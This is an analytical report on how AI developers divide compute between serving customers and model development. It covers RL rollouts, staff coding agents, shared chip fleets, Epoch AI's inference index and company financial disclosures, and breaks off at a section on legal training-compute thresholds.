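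These agents' work doesn't fit "training" or "serving", because no backward pass follows their output and no customer receives it, though Anthropic books it as research and development. OpenAI sorted its researchers' agent tokens by type of work and found that code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and grew through August. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs also rose, while high-level planning remained a tiny fraction. When an agent finds a bug that was spoiling a training run, the next model improves even though none of the agent's text enters its training data.

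Some of this work benefits customers instead. The Tribune reports that OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, helped improve its serving software and cut the cost of serving by 20 per cent. Agents are not yet reliable at this kind of task. In the second report, they succeeded without help in 25 per cent of attempts to write code for inference and serving, compared with 79 per cent for monitoring training runs.

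### A test for tokens with two purposes

Two questions separate most of these cases. Would the developer have spent the money without customers outside the company, paying or free? And would its models be worse without the tokens? The first answer shows which budget caused the spending, and the second shows whether the spending made the models more capable.

| Use | Spending without the user? | Models worse without the tokens? | Classification |
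|---|---|---|---|
| Chat that nobody reuses | No | No | Deployment |
| Customer sessions that Cursor trains on | No | Yes, slightly | Generation is deployment; the update is capability |
| Staff agents working on the next model | Yes | Probably | Capability |
| Staff agents improving the serving software | No | No | Deployment |
| Finance staff drafting a budget | Yes | No | Overhead |

An ordinary chat is easy to classify as inference, because it happens only when a user asks for something and no later model depends on the reply. Cursor's sessions are harder to classify because they both serve the programmer and supply training data. The programmer would have asked for the code anyway, so Cursor would have paid to generate it even without training on it. Only the feedback collection, the updates and the tests are additional, and counting the generation as capability spending too would count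 the same chips twice. A forecaster who subtracts all of Cursor's serving from its total compute therefore gets the amount of development compute about right, but underestimates what that compute achieves.

The split changes if a developer offers a free or discounted service to collect data. Some requests would then not exist without the training purpose, and their cost should count as capability spending. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer has this motive, since a free service also attracts future subscribers. The test excludes revenue because customers' payments help fund the next training run, so counting them would make every paid chat capability spending and remove the distinction.

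The second question, whether the models would be worse without the tokens, is harder to answer for staff agents. Many of their tokens go into failed attempts, and no model would be worse without any particular one. The same is true of human experiments, which everyone counts as research, so it makes sense to ask the question about a whole type of work rather than each token. There is decent evidence that without staff agents the models would be worse, or at least arrive later. In a survey of 101 research staff at OpenAI, the median answer was that they would give up 30 per cent of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months. That is far more than the agents seem to cost, but the choice was hypothetical and the respondents don't pay for the compute.

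The length of the delay is harder to estimate. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report says AI makes its internal research significantly faster, but Anthropic does not yet believe the work is going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. On OpenAI's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024. OpenAI warns that its models score higher on its own version, so agents may not explain any of the gap. Since agent use grew more than tenfold in 2026, any effect on the index has so far been small or delayed.

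Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the share of its chips used by its own staff and agents, which would be the most useful number for a forecaster. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

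## One fleet of chips for serving and training

Developers publish little about how they divide their computing between serving customers and training models, and outsiders can't reliably infer the split from how many chips are suited to generation and how many to training. Rollouts are part of training, but they run on the same chips as customers' requests, often with the same software, and a developer can move a chip from one job to the other within hours.

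### Taking turns, splitting up and sharing a chip

In the simplest layout for RL, all the chips generate rollouts and then all of them update the weights. Yang, Li and Wen (2026) timed this in *CTRL* with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on four Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics cards. Generation took 56 per cent of each step, learning took 39 per cent, and switching between the two took 5 per cent. Switching takes a larger share of the time when answers are short. It took 21 per cent on programming exercises with answers averaging 70 tokens, and 1 per cent on H100s with answers of about 8,500 tokens.

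Generation's share ranged from 32 to 71 per cent across their eight workloads. On the H100s it was 55 per cent, well below the 91 per cent that He and colleagues measured with a similar length limit, so the highest shares probably depend partly on the software and settings used.

A developer can also put generation and updates on separate pools of chips, so that neither has to stop for the other. Apple does this on Google's TPUs with a system called RLAX (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, *RLAX*, 2025). One pool trains the model and sends each new version of the weights to a store in memory. Groups of TPUs in the other pool fetch the weights and generate rollouts, and separate programs check the answers. The team adapted its training software to generate the rollouts, so the code isn't cleanly separated into training and serving either.

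The two pools don't wait for each other, so RLAX has one setting for how often the generators fetch new weights and another for how old a rollout can be when the trainer uses it. Apple usually has the generators fetch new weights every 16 versions and accepts rollouts up to 32 versions old. Using 1,024 TPUs for 12 hours and 48 minutes (about 13,100 chip-hours), RLAX improved QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, by 12.8 per cent on recent programming-contest problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. The model can evidently learn from fairly stale rollouts, though this single result can't show how much the staleness hurt performance.

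The pool sizes are a poor guide to how much generation a run needs. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, reports four runs in which models learned to fix software using tools.

| Model and chips | Chips generating | Chips updating | Generation's share of chips | Time the trainer spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 235 billion weights, H200 | 192 | 64 | 75% | 30% |
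| Qwen3, 235 billion weights, H200, different software | 64 | 32 | 67% | 60% |
| GLM-5, H200 | 128 | 128 | 50% | 74% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion weights, GB300 | 24 | 32, later 48 | 43%, later 33% | 30–60% |

In all four runs the trainer was short of rollouts, including the one where it had twice as many chips as the generators. In the run with 192 generating chips, the trainer could process 2.75 rollouts a second but received 1.95. If output grew in proportion to chips, it would have taken about 270 generating chips to keep the 64 updating chips fully supplied. The system also discarded 60 per cent of the rollouts it started, because it launched more than it needed and dropped the slowest. With GLM-5, the trainer could have used rollouts about five times as fast as they arrived, partly because every attempt succeeded on 55 per cent of the problems and the software filtered out many of those groups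 of attempts.

Someone counting chips in the GLM-5 run would record half of them as training hardware, although those chips spent three quarters of their time waiting for inference. A developer can't always avoid this waiting by using fewer training chips, because the trainer needs enough of them to hold the model and a reasonably large batch.

Yang and colleagues propose a further layout in which every chip generates rollouts and updates the model at the same time. Memory speed limits generation, while arithmetic speed limits the update. An H100's main arithmetic units were active 10 per cent of the time when it only generated and 56 per cent when it only updated. Updating alone used 26 per cent of the chip's memory bandwidth. Compared with generation alone, running both jobs together raised arithmetic activity from 10 to 51 per cent and hardly changed memory traffic.

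The obstacle is memory, because the trainer needs 16 bytes of data per weight. For the 8-billion-weight model spread over four graphics cards, that is 30.5 gibibytes per card, but each card has only 24. CTRL keeps this data in the host computer's main memory and copies the model to the cards a few layers at a time. It trains on each finished batch immediately, but holds back the new weights if releasing them would make the unfinished rollouts too old.

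Yang and colleagues tested their own system, which runs training and generation on each chip at the same time. With the same training code, it was 1.10 to 1.26 times as fast as alternating between the two. On H100s, it was also 1.10 to 1.30 times as fast as the best split of the chips into separate pools. These gains are moderate, and the tests used four or eight GPUs and models of 8 to 14 billion weights. Running existing training and generation software side by side on H100s was slower than alternating.

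Companies that serve customers already use the same idle arithmetic in another way. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains that processing a prompt, like training, needs a lot of arithmetic, so the software processes the next customers' prompts while it generates the current answers. Epoch AI calculates, under idealised assumptions, that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, a large open model, has no spare arithmetic once it handles about 870 requests at a time with 8,000-token prompts, or about 130 with 25,000-token prompts. An RL system whose agents read long files has a similar mix of work, so it may have less idle arithmetic for updates than the CTRL tests on mathematics problems suggest.

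A chip that runs both serving and training cannot sensibly be classified as a training chip or an inference chip, even for a single second.

### Rollouts far from the trainer

In pretraining, groups of chips each work on part of a batch and must combine their gradients before updating the weights. For the Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, the gradients take up 470 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending them once over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes more than six minutes, while a pretraining step normally lasts seconds. Pretraining in its usual form therefore needs very fast links across the whole cluster.

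Rollouts don't depend on one another, so the groups of chips that generate them don't need to exchange data. In one run, Chen and colleagues split 192 generating chips into 24 groups of eight, each with its own copy of the model. The groups send back little data. A batch of 512 rollouts, each at the 32,000-token limit, takes about 66 megabytes at four bytes per token, or twice that with the recorded token probabilities.

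The large transfer is from the trainer to the generators, because every group of generators needs the new weights. Chen and colleagues generated with one byte per weight, so the weights took up 235 gigabytes and would take about three minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second. At 1.95 rollouts a second, a batch took a little over four minutes, so sending every version would keep the connection busy about 70 per cent of the time. If the generators reloaded at every sixteenth version, as Apple's do, it would be busy less than 5 per cent of the time. Because training can tolerate stale weights, a developer can put the generators in another building or country.

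In 2025, Prime Intellect, which developed the software for two of Chen and colleagues' runs, carried out INTELLECT-2, a distributed run in which contributors' GPUs around the world generated the rollouts and a central cluster updated the model. If a contributor drops out, the system loses only the rollouts in progress and can get more from another contributor. Rollouts can also run on chips too slow for a chat service, because no user is waiting to read them.

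Within a group, the chips still need fast links because they pass intermediate results to one another for every token. Large mixture-of-experts models need large groups. Chen and colleagues used two groups of 64 GPUs to generate with GLM-5. Scattered single chips are therefore useful mainly for smaller models, and a frontier developer would look for whole spare racks in its fleet.

### Moving chips by the hour

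Customer demand rises and falls over the day, so a company that buys enough chips for its busiest hour has spare ones at night. Suppose serving needs 70 chips for twelve hours and 30 for the other twelve, and development needs 50 on average. Separate fleets would need 120 chips in total. A shared fleet would need only 100, because development could use 30 chips in the busy hours and 70 in the quiet ones. The measured share of the shared fleet serving customers would be 70 per cent at midday and 30 per cent at midnight.

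DeepSeek has reported that it runs its service on fewer nodes at night and releases the rest for research and training. Apple built RLAX so that more urgent jobs, such as inference workloads, can take back its TPUs at any moment. The controlling program saves a snapshot of the weights, its place in the list of prompts and the state of its random-number generators, usually once per training step, and an interrupted run resumes from the last snapshot. It doesn't save the caches of half-written rollouts, because the system can regenerate them.

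Rollouts fit into such gaps more easily than updates do. Eight H200s can hold Qwen3's 235 billion weights for generation, with plenty of room for caches. Updating the same model at 16 bytes per weight takes about 3.8 terabytes of memory, more than three times what those eight chips have. The chips doing the update also need fast links to the rest of the trainer. A serving group that becomes free for six hours can start generating rollouts as soon as it has loaded the right weights.

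The evidence for the leading American companies is thinner. In April 2026 Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. This could mean that Anthropic moves its own chips between jobs, or that it rents extra ones when they are cheaper. The report is at least consistent with the company's position at the time, when its capacity fell short of demand and it had capped customers' use during peak hours. It also fits Anthropic's description of its compute as a single shared resource, and Patel and AJ's report of a company that generates synthetic data on idle serving chips.

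If this kind of reallocation is common, the number of chips a company bought for serving overstates the number it uses for serving. The error could be large for a developer whose customers are mostly in one part of the world and work office hours, and small for one with steady traffic around the clock.

### What a chip seller can count

Chip sellers and market analysts often divide demand into training and inference. A seller knows what it shipped and to whom, and may ask its customers what they run. At best, this shows how much of the demand is for each operation, not what the operation is used for.

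A single developer had all 100 chips in the earlier example. The two shares can be further apart when there are other buyers. Suppose a frontier developer buys 40 of 100 chips and other companies buy the other 60. The developer uses 12 to serve customers, 20 for rollouts and synthetic data, and 8 for work with a backward pass. The other companies use 45 to run finished models and 15 for training.

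| Question | Chips | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all the chips performs inference? | 12 + 20 + 45 of 100 | 77% |
| What share of all the chips serves users? | 12 + 45 of 100 | 57% |
| What share of the developer's chips serves users? | 12 of 40 | 30% |

A forecaster of frontier progress needs the 30 per cent figure, but the seller could truthfully report 77 per cent. The other buyers also raise the seller's figure, and their share of the total is changing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A seller's inference share could therefore change because its mix of buyers changed, even if no developer used its chips differently.

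Published estimates of inference's share also differ in what they count. The news site Forkast repeats a figure from the trade publication HPCWire that inference made up 47 per cent of AI workloads in July 2026. A workload may occupy one chip or ten thousand, so this figure does not measure inference's share of chips, let alone spending.

More specialised hardware would make it only slightly easier to tell training compute from inference compute. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on running AI agents, notes a widespread belief that agents will need more specialised chips, and gives Nvidia's Rubin CPX as an early example. If developers bought separate chips for generation and for updates, sales would show more clearly how compute was split between the two, but not whether the generated output was for customers or for training.

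### Epoch AI's inference index

Sales figures usually compare chips by peak arithmetic speed, which is a poor guide to how well they generate tokens. On 9 November 2026, Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips (*Our latest work*). The index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once in agent-style work. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the research.

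On 18 November Epoch AI applied the index to all the AI chips sold so far. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the fleet's capacity for agentic inference grew by a factor of 4.6 (90 per cent range 4.2 to 5.1), while its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.6. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which accounted for about 73 per cent of the fleet's agentic capacity by mid-2026 but only 50 per cent of its peak arithmetic. A GB300, the newest Blackwell chip in wide use, has eight times the agentic capacity of an H200 but a much smaller lead in arithmetic.

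The gap means that the efficiency of RL rollouts can improve faster than that of updates. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives about 1.8 times as much agentic generation per unit of peak arithmetic. In the earlier example, generating a token took as much chip time as 40N FLOP at peak speed, and training on it took 20N. If generation became 1.8 times as efficient and the update stayed the same, generation would take about 23N, and its share of the chip time would fall from 67 per cent to 53. Each step would take about 29 per cent less chip time. A developer that gave the same share of a typical fleet to RL could then run about 3.7 times as many steps as a year earlier, compared with 2.6 times from the growth in arithmetic alone.

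That is an upper estimate for most current RL, because few rollouts resemble the index's workload. The runs that Chen and colleagues describe had limits of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, and many mathematics rollouts are far shorter. Context length greatly affects throughput. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 if prompts were 8,000 tokens long, but only 500 million if they were 128,000. Those figures assume that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second. Rollouts have no such minimum, so a developer can run them in larger batches if the caches fit in memory.

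The same May analysis found a smaller gap, with memory bandwidth growing 4.1 times a year and compute 3.4 times. Epoch AI concluded that inference capacity for a fixed model would grow about 3.4 times a year for both short and long contexts. The November figure covers a different set of chips, a longer context and links between chips, so part of the 4.6 reflects the choice of workload. A test on Kimi K3 also found that a GB300 delivered about half the throughput predicted from the index. This wouldn't affect the growth rate if older chips fell short by the same proportion. But software for new chips is often less mature, so newer chips may have fallen further short, which would mean that actual growth was slower.

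The gap will probably narrow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is already less than the whole fleet's 4.6-fold growth. Moving from the H200 to the GB300 brought an eightfold gain per chip, and Epoch AI expects a gain of about 2.2 times from the next step, Nvidia's VR200.

Old chips are good enough for rollouts if the rollouts are short or the chips would otherwise sit idle. For agents with very long contexts, however, the index implies that it takes about eight H200s to replace one GB300. The gap is smaller for the arithmetic that updates need. A developer training such agents would want its newest chips for generation, but it would also want them for serving its customers' coding agents. Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply,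 so rollouts and customers are likely to compete for the same racks.

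## What company accounts show about serving and development

Company accounts divide computing costs by purpose, which a count of chips cannot do. A company would normally record the cost of rollouts and synthetic data as research and development, so a split between serving and development based on accounts should already count them as development.

A developer's research and development expenses can still leave out some of the compute used to generate training data for a new model. The customer sessions that Cursor trains on stay in its cost of revenue, and the compute behind Arcee's rewritten text or MiniMax's answers from Claude appears in another company's accounts.

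Outsiders had no company accounts for a leading developer until MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and Anthropic published its prospectus in October. Before then, they relied on investor documents that reached journalists.

### OpenAI's 2024 budget

The first usable split between development and serving came from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024. According to Epoch AI's summary of press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute that year, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute. The research figure was one year's charge for spending that OpenAI spread over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending and added it to training to get $5 billion of development compute. Serving therefore took 26 per cent of the $6.8 billion total.

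Spreading the spending over three years instead of two would put research at $3 billion and lower serving's share only to 23 per cent. The $1.8 billion presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot, which is a larger gap. That omission understates the share of compute that goes to users of OpenAI's models, but doesn't affect the amount that OpenAI spent on development. The documents also included a projection for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI considers the totals roughly right because OpenAI's revenue was about $3.7 billion, and $1.8 billion of inference would leave a plausible margin of about 50 per cent.

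Epoch AI then estimated what the final training runs cost. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The logarithmic midpoints of those ranges give about 185 million chip-hours and $390 million, so GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the roughly $500 million that Epoch AI attributes to all final runs, which together make up about a tenth of spending on development compute.

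Reinforcement learning accounts for little of the 2024 figure. For o1, o3 and their smaller versions, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took between 1 and 30 per cent of the compute used to train the underlying model, which it presumed to be GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. If GPT-4o took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even 30 per cent of that would have cost about $34 million, with chips running at 10 per cent of peak speed and costing $2 an hour each. No one outside OpenAI knows how much of the other nine tenths of the development budget went to generation.

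### MiniMax, Z.ai and the error bars

Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for the two Chinese companies, which had to disclose their development compute in order to list. They matched each company's spending to the models it released about a quarter later, took the FLOP for each model from Epoch AI's database or estimated it, and converted FLOP into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

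The estimated compute cost is about $25 million for a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain, assuming chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, 23 per cent utilisation and a price of $2 per chip-hour. The same method gives final-run shares of 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai.

Uncertainty about utilisation weakens cost estimates for any model with much reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu give two conflicting ranges, 5 to 20 per cent and 1 to 10 per cent, with midpoints of about 10 and 3 per cent on a logarithmic scale. At the higher midpoint, 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning costs $5.6 million, and at the lower it costs $18 million. The final run of the model above would cost $30 million at the higher midpoint and $42 million at the lower. A final-run share of 12 per cent would likewise rise to 17 per cent.

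The error bars come from 50,000 random combinations of utilisation, price and uncertain FLOP counts. Each draw applied one utilisation and one price to all of a company's models, because these were assumed to reflect the market and the period. Errors therefore don't cancel out across models, and the ranges are wide. For MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 alone, the 90 per cent range is $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is 12.2 per cent, with a range of 6.4 to 23.5. This understates the share, because the calculation removes the video models' training but leaves the rest of the research on them in the development budget.

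Z.ai's disclosed figure covers only the computing it rented, so if it also did research on its own machines, its final-run share is lower than 12.3 per cent. For MiniMax, Denain and Wu use $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, while a separate Epoch AI table has $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. These can't both be right, and if the nine-month label is correct, the twelve-month total was more than $141 million and the 22.6 per cent figure is too high.

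The same table gives the companies' spending on serving:

| Company and period | Serving | Development compute | Serving's share | Final runs as a share of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.8 billion | $5 billion | 26% | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $38 million | $142 million | 21% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $9 million | $183 million | 5% | 12.3% |
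| Anthropic, 2025, estimated from press reports | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion | 40% | No estimate |

The last column uses Denain and Wu's periods, which differ slightly from the periods in the first column. None of the four spent more on serving than on development.

### Anthropic's first half of 2026

Anthropic's prospectus is the best evidence so far, because it covers a frontier company and gives figures for two periods on the same basis. Tom's Hardware worked out the split from the filing's cost lines. The revenue, the total and the cost of revenue come straight from the accounts, and the other two rows are estimates.

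| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14 times |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times |
| Serving paying customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3 times |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4 times |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9 times |

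Serving paying customers fell from 44 per cent of the compute bill to 27 per cent, even though revenue rose fourteenfold that year. The share left for research and other uses therefore grew despite the boom in customers.

Purchase timing explains part of this. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and records the expense as the capacity arrives, so its compute expense for early 2026 mostly reflects decisions made before demand surged. With that supply fixed, Anthropic earned far more revenue per dollar of serving compute than before. It credits some of the improvement to efficiency, but also says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". With more chips, it would presumably have served more customers and spent more on serving.

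The estimate for free access looks reasonable against an older source. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* reported that Anthropic's projected gross margin for 2025 was 50 per cent for paying users and 47 per cent with non-paying users included. Free users would then cost about 3 per cent of revenue. The same share of revenue in the first half of 2026 would be $0.49 billion, somewhat below the ceiling of $0.64 billion. The gap between the two margins was 15 points in 2024, so the cost of free access has fallen sharply relative to Anthropic's revenue as that revenue has grown.

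#### The 2025 total

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $7.3 billion in 2025, according to the filing, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of $6.8 billion was about 7 per cent too low. It was based on a press report of $4.1 billion for training and a 40 per cent gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue.

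The missing $0.5 billion could be free access, staff use or infrastructure that the press report left out. Epoch AI's split between serving and training also looks roughly plausible. Cost of revenue was $1.02 billion in the first half of 2025, so for serving to total $2.7 billion over the year, the second half would have to be about $1.7 billion, on revenue of about $3.4 billion. That implies a margin of about 50 per cent, between the 12 per cent of early 2025 and the 85 per cent of early 2026. If $2.7 billion is right for serving, up to $4.6 billion was left for everything else. That is 63 per cent of the total, compared with 60 per cent in Epoch AI's estimate, a difference that would hardly affect a forecast.

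### Moving the doubtful items

The $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use isn't quite the same as capability spending. Three items could move the figure.

Tom's Hardware puts free access at $0.64 billion at most. If the true figure were close to zero, the development line would rise to $6.57 billion.

Some of the staff use of Claude counted in the development line is overhead or helps the company serve customers. Claude made more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and most of that work probably helps build models. The company doesn't publish how much compute this internal use takes. Suppose that it takes a tenth of the development line, and that none of it improves a model.

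Idle capacity is harder to classify as serving or development. In a shared fleet, some chips are always broken, between jobs or in reserve for a sudden rise in demand. A company short of compute has little reason to leave chips idle, but it may well hold some back for its busiest hours. Anthropic might, for example, book a tenth of its compute as development when it was spare capacity for customers. Conversely, a tenth of its cost of revenue might be for chips booked as serving that did research at night.

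The table applies these treatments to both periods. The 10 per cent figures are deliberately large assumptions, since the earlier guess for OpenAI put staff use at 3 to 9 per cent of development compute.

| What counts as capability spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except paid serving, plus a tenth of paid serving | $1.41 billion (61%) | $6.80 billion (76%) |
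| Everything except paid serving | $1.31 billion (56%) | $6.57 billion (73%) |
| The same, without free access | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| The same, also without internal use | $1.08 billion (46%) | $5.34 billion (60%) |
| The same, also without idle capacity | $0.85 billion (36%) | $4.44 billion (50%) |

Estimates of capability spending for early 2026 range from half to three quarters of the compute bill, and a forecaster who needs the level should use the whole range. The growth rate is much more certain. Capability spending rose about fivefold in a year in every row, because each row's rule removes the same share of spending in both periods.

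Growth would be uncertain only if Anthropic had changed its own rules between 2025 and 2026. Even then, taking the highest figure for 2025 and the lowest for 2026, development grew 3.1 times, against 2.3 times for the cost of serving paying customers. So development grew faster than serving wherever the doubtful items are counted.

OnlyCFO's trial reclassification, which moves half of research and development spending into cost of revenue, would shift far more money. It would lower Anthropic's gross margin in the first half of 2026 from 85 per cent to about 55.5 per cent. That implies a research and development budget of about $9.7 billion, and compute made up at least 61 per cent of it. Model versions released in the six months to September brought in over 80 per cent of third-quarter revenue, so Anthropic has to keep training just to maintain its sales.

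This is a fair point about profit, but it doesn't mean Anthropic spends less on capabilities. A model it trains to keep its customers is as much of an advance as one it trains out of curiosity. If competition forces the spending, the spending may even be more dependable.

### What Anthropic doesn't disclose

Anthropic has not published how it divides the cost of its shared chips, and it could be using any of several rules. It could charge each job for its chip-hours at a single average price or at the price of the chips used. It could charge for the capacity it reserves for a job or only for the time the job runs. These rules divide the cost differently for a group of chips that serves customers by day and generates rollouts at night. The filing gives no percentage breakdown by chip type that would help an outsider work out which rule Anthropic uses.

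According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Anthropic has built its own "orchestration layer", software that assigns workloads to chips across several cloud companies. The company must have most of the data, because the software needs information about each job to place it.

It also doesn't separate training from research or from internal use, and it gives no figure for final training runs. Most importantly here, it doesn't disclose how much of the development compute is used for generation. If rollouts, synthetic data and staff agents take 20 per cent of development compute, then inference as an operation, including paid serving and free access, would account for 47 per cent of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026. If they take 60 per cent, the figure is 74 per cent. In both cases, users receive the output of at most 34 per cent of the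 compute. The accounts therefore allow a fairly good estimate of the share that serves users, but not of the share used for inference.

#### Fees to cloud companies

Anthropic counts the cut that cloud companies take for reselling Claude as a sales and marketing expense. Partner fees and marketing together reduce what it keeps of each dollar of revenue from 85 cents to 66, a difference of about $3.1 billion in the half-year. If part of a partner's fee pays for chips that run Claude, Anthropic's compute bill leaves out that serving compute. For example, if a quarter of the $3.1 billion paid for such chips, serving's share would rise from 27 per cent to about 32. The amount spent on development would stay the same, so it is the better figure to use.

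#### Revenue from distillation

OnlyCFO reports that 5 to 7 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2026 came from companies using its products in breach of its policies, and interprets this as mainly distillation, in which other developers train on Claude's answers. Applied to first-half revenue, that share is $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. The lower figure is about 500 times the earlier estimate of $1.6 million, at list prices, for MiniMax's 13 million exchanges.

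Either those exchanges were much longer than the estimate assumed, or distillation had become far more common by mid-2026, or the category includes other breaches. Anthropic's amended filing in November gave no further detail on what distillation contributes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

At 15 cents of serving cost per dollar of revenue, these customers would have used about $120 million to $170 million of Anthropic's compute, or less than 2 per cent of the total. That is a small share for Anthropic, but it is similar to MiniMax's entire development compute, which Denain and Wu put at $141 million. For companies catching up with the frontier, a budget that leaves out bought tokens may therefore miss a substantial part of what went into their models.

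### The third quarter of 2026

Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November added results up to September. Compute cost the company $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. That was about three quarters more than the $5.6 billion Forlini gives for the second quarter. Revenue grew 47 per cent over the same period, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue per dollar of compute, which had climbed from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08, fell to about $1.72.

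Much of the jump in compute spending came from higher prices. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) quotes the company as attributing the loss primarily to $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts, and $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme. Anthropic doesn't publish the price difference. If short-term compute cost twice as much per chip-hour, the $9.9 billion bought as much computing as $7.4 billion would have at long-contract prices. If all of the second quarter's compute came at the lower price, the amount of computing then grew by about a third, while spending grew by three quarters.

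In that example $2.5 billion of the bill is a premium for buying late, and how it is split between serving and development depends on an allocation rule that Anthropic does not disclose. If Anthropic charges every job the same average price and development uses two thirds of the chips, development bears about $1.7 billion of the premium. If it charges the whole premium to serving, because customers' demand made it necessary, development spending is about $1.7 billion lower for the same research. This bookkeeping change would shift more spending than moving free access did in the first half. From the third quarter on, Anthropic's development spending in dollars is a less reliable guide to the compute behind its next model.

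Compute and infrastructure made up $18.8 billion of Anthropic's $34.5 billion in operating expenses in the nine months to September, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. The article puts purchases and leases due in the following twelve months at $69.8 billion, almost all for compute. Anthropic's compute bill for the previous twelve months was about $21.7 billion. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because lease payments and recorded expenses don't fall in the same months, but the company has evidently committed itself to a much larger fleet. It has made no commitment about how to divide that fleet between serving and development.

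### OpenAI since 2024

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and its later figures are less detailed. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron and that the Financial Times verified them. The accounts record revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, made up close to half of those costs and about 81 per cent of the cost of revenue.

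Those payments don't give a compute total, because OpenAI also owed Microsoft a share of its revenue and bought compute from other companies. But they are close to a separate estimate of the total. OpenAI expected to spend about $9 billion on development compute in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that development took about half of its compute. That implies a total of roughly $18 billion, compared with payments to Microsoft of a little under $17 billion. The estimate also fits the growth in OpenAI's computing capacity, which Epoch AI reports was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Average capacity therefore about tripled between 2024 and 2025, while spending, by these figures, rose 2.6 times, from $6.8 billion to $18 billion.

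If the estimate is right, OpenAI's development compute grew 1.8-fold in 2025 and its serving compute about fivefold, from $1.8 billion to $9 billion. Part of the increase in serving may come from differences in measurement, because the 2024 figure leaves out Microsoft's own use of the models and Epoch AI's 2025 split counts chips, not dollars. Even so, serving grew faster than development at OpenAI, while development grew faster at Anthropic, so a single inference share for "the labs" would hide opposite trends. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses that pay by use, while OpenAI has far more users on ChatGPT, many of whom pay nothing.

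## Counting generated tokens in training totals and legal thresholds

Company accounts cover a whole business, but laws on frontier AI mostly apply to individual models. The European Union, California and New York all identify those models by the FLOP used to train them. That total was easy to define when nearly all of it was pretraining. Training now includes so much generation that a model close to a legal threshold can fall above or below it, depending on which generated tokens count.

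### One model, four totals

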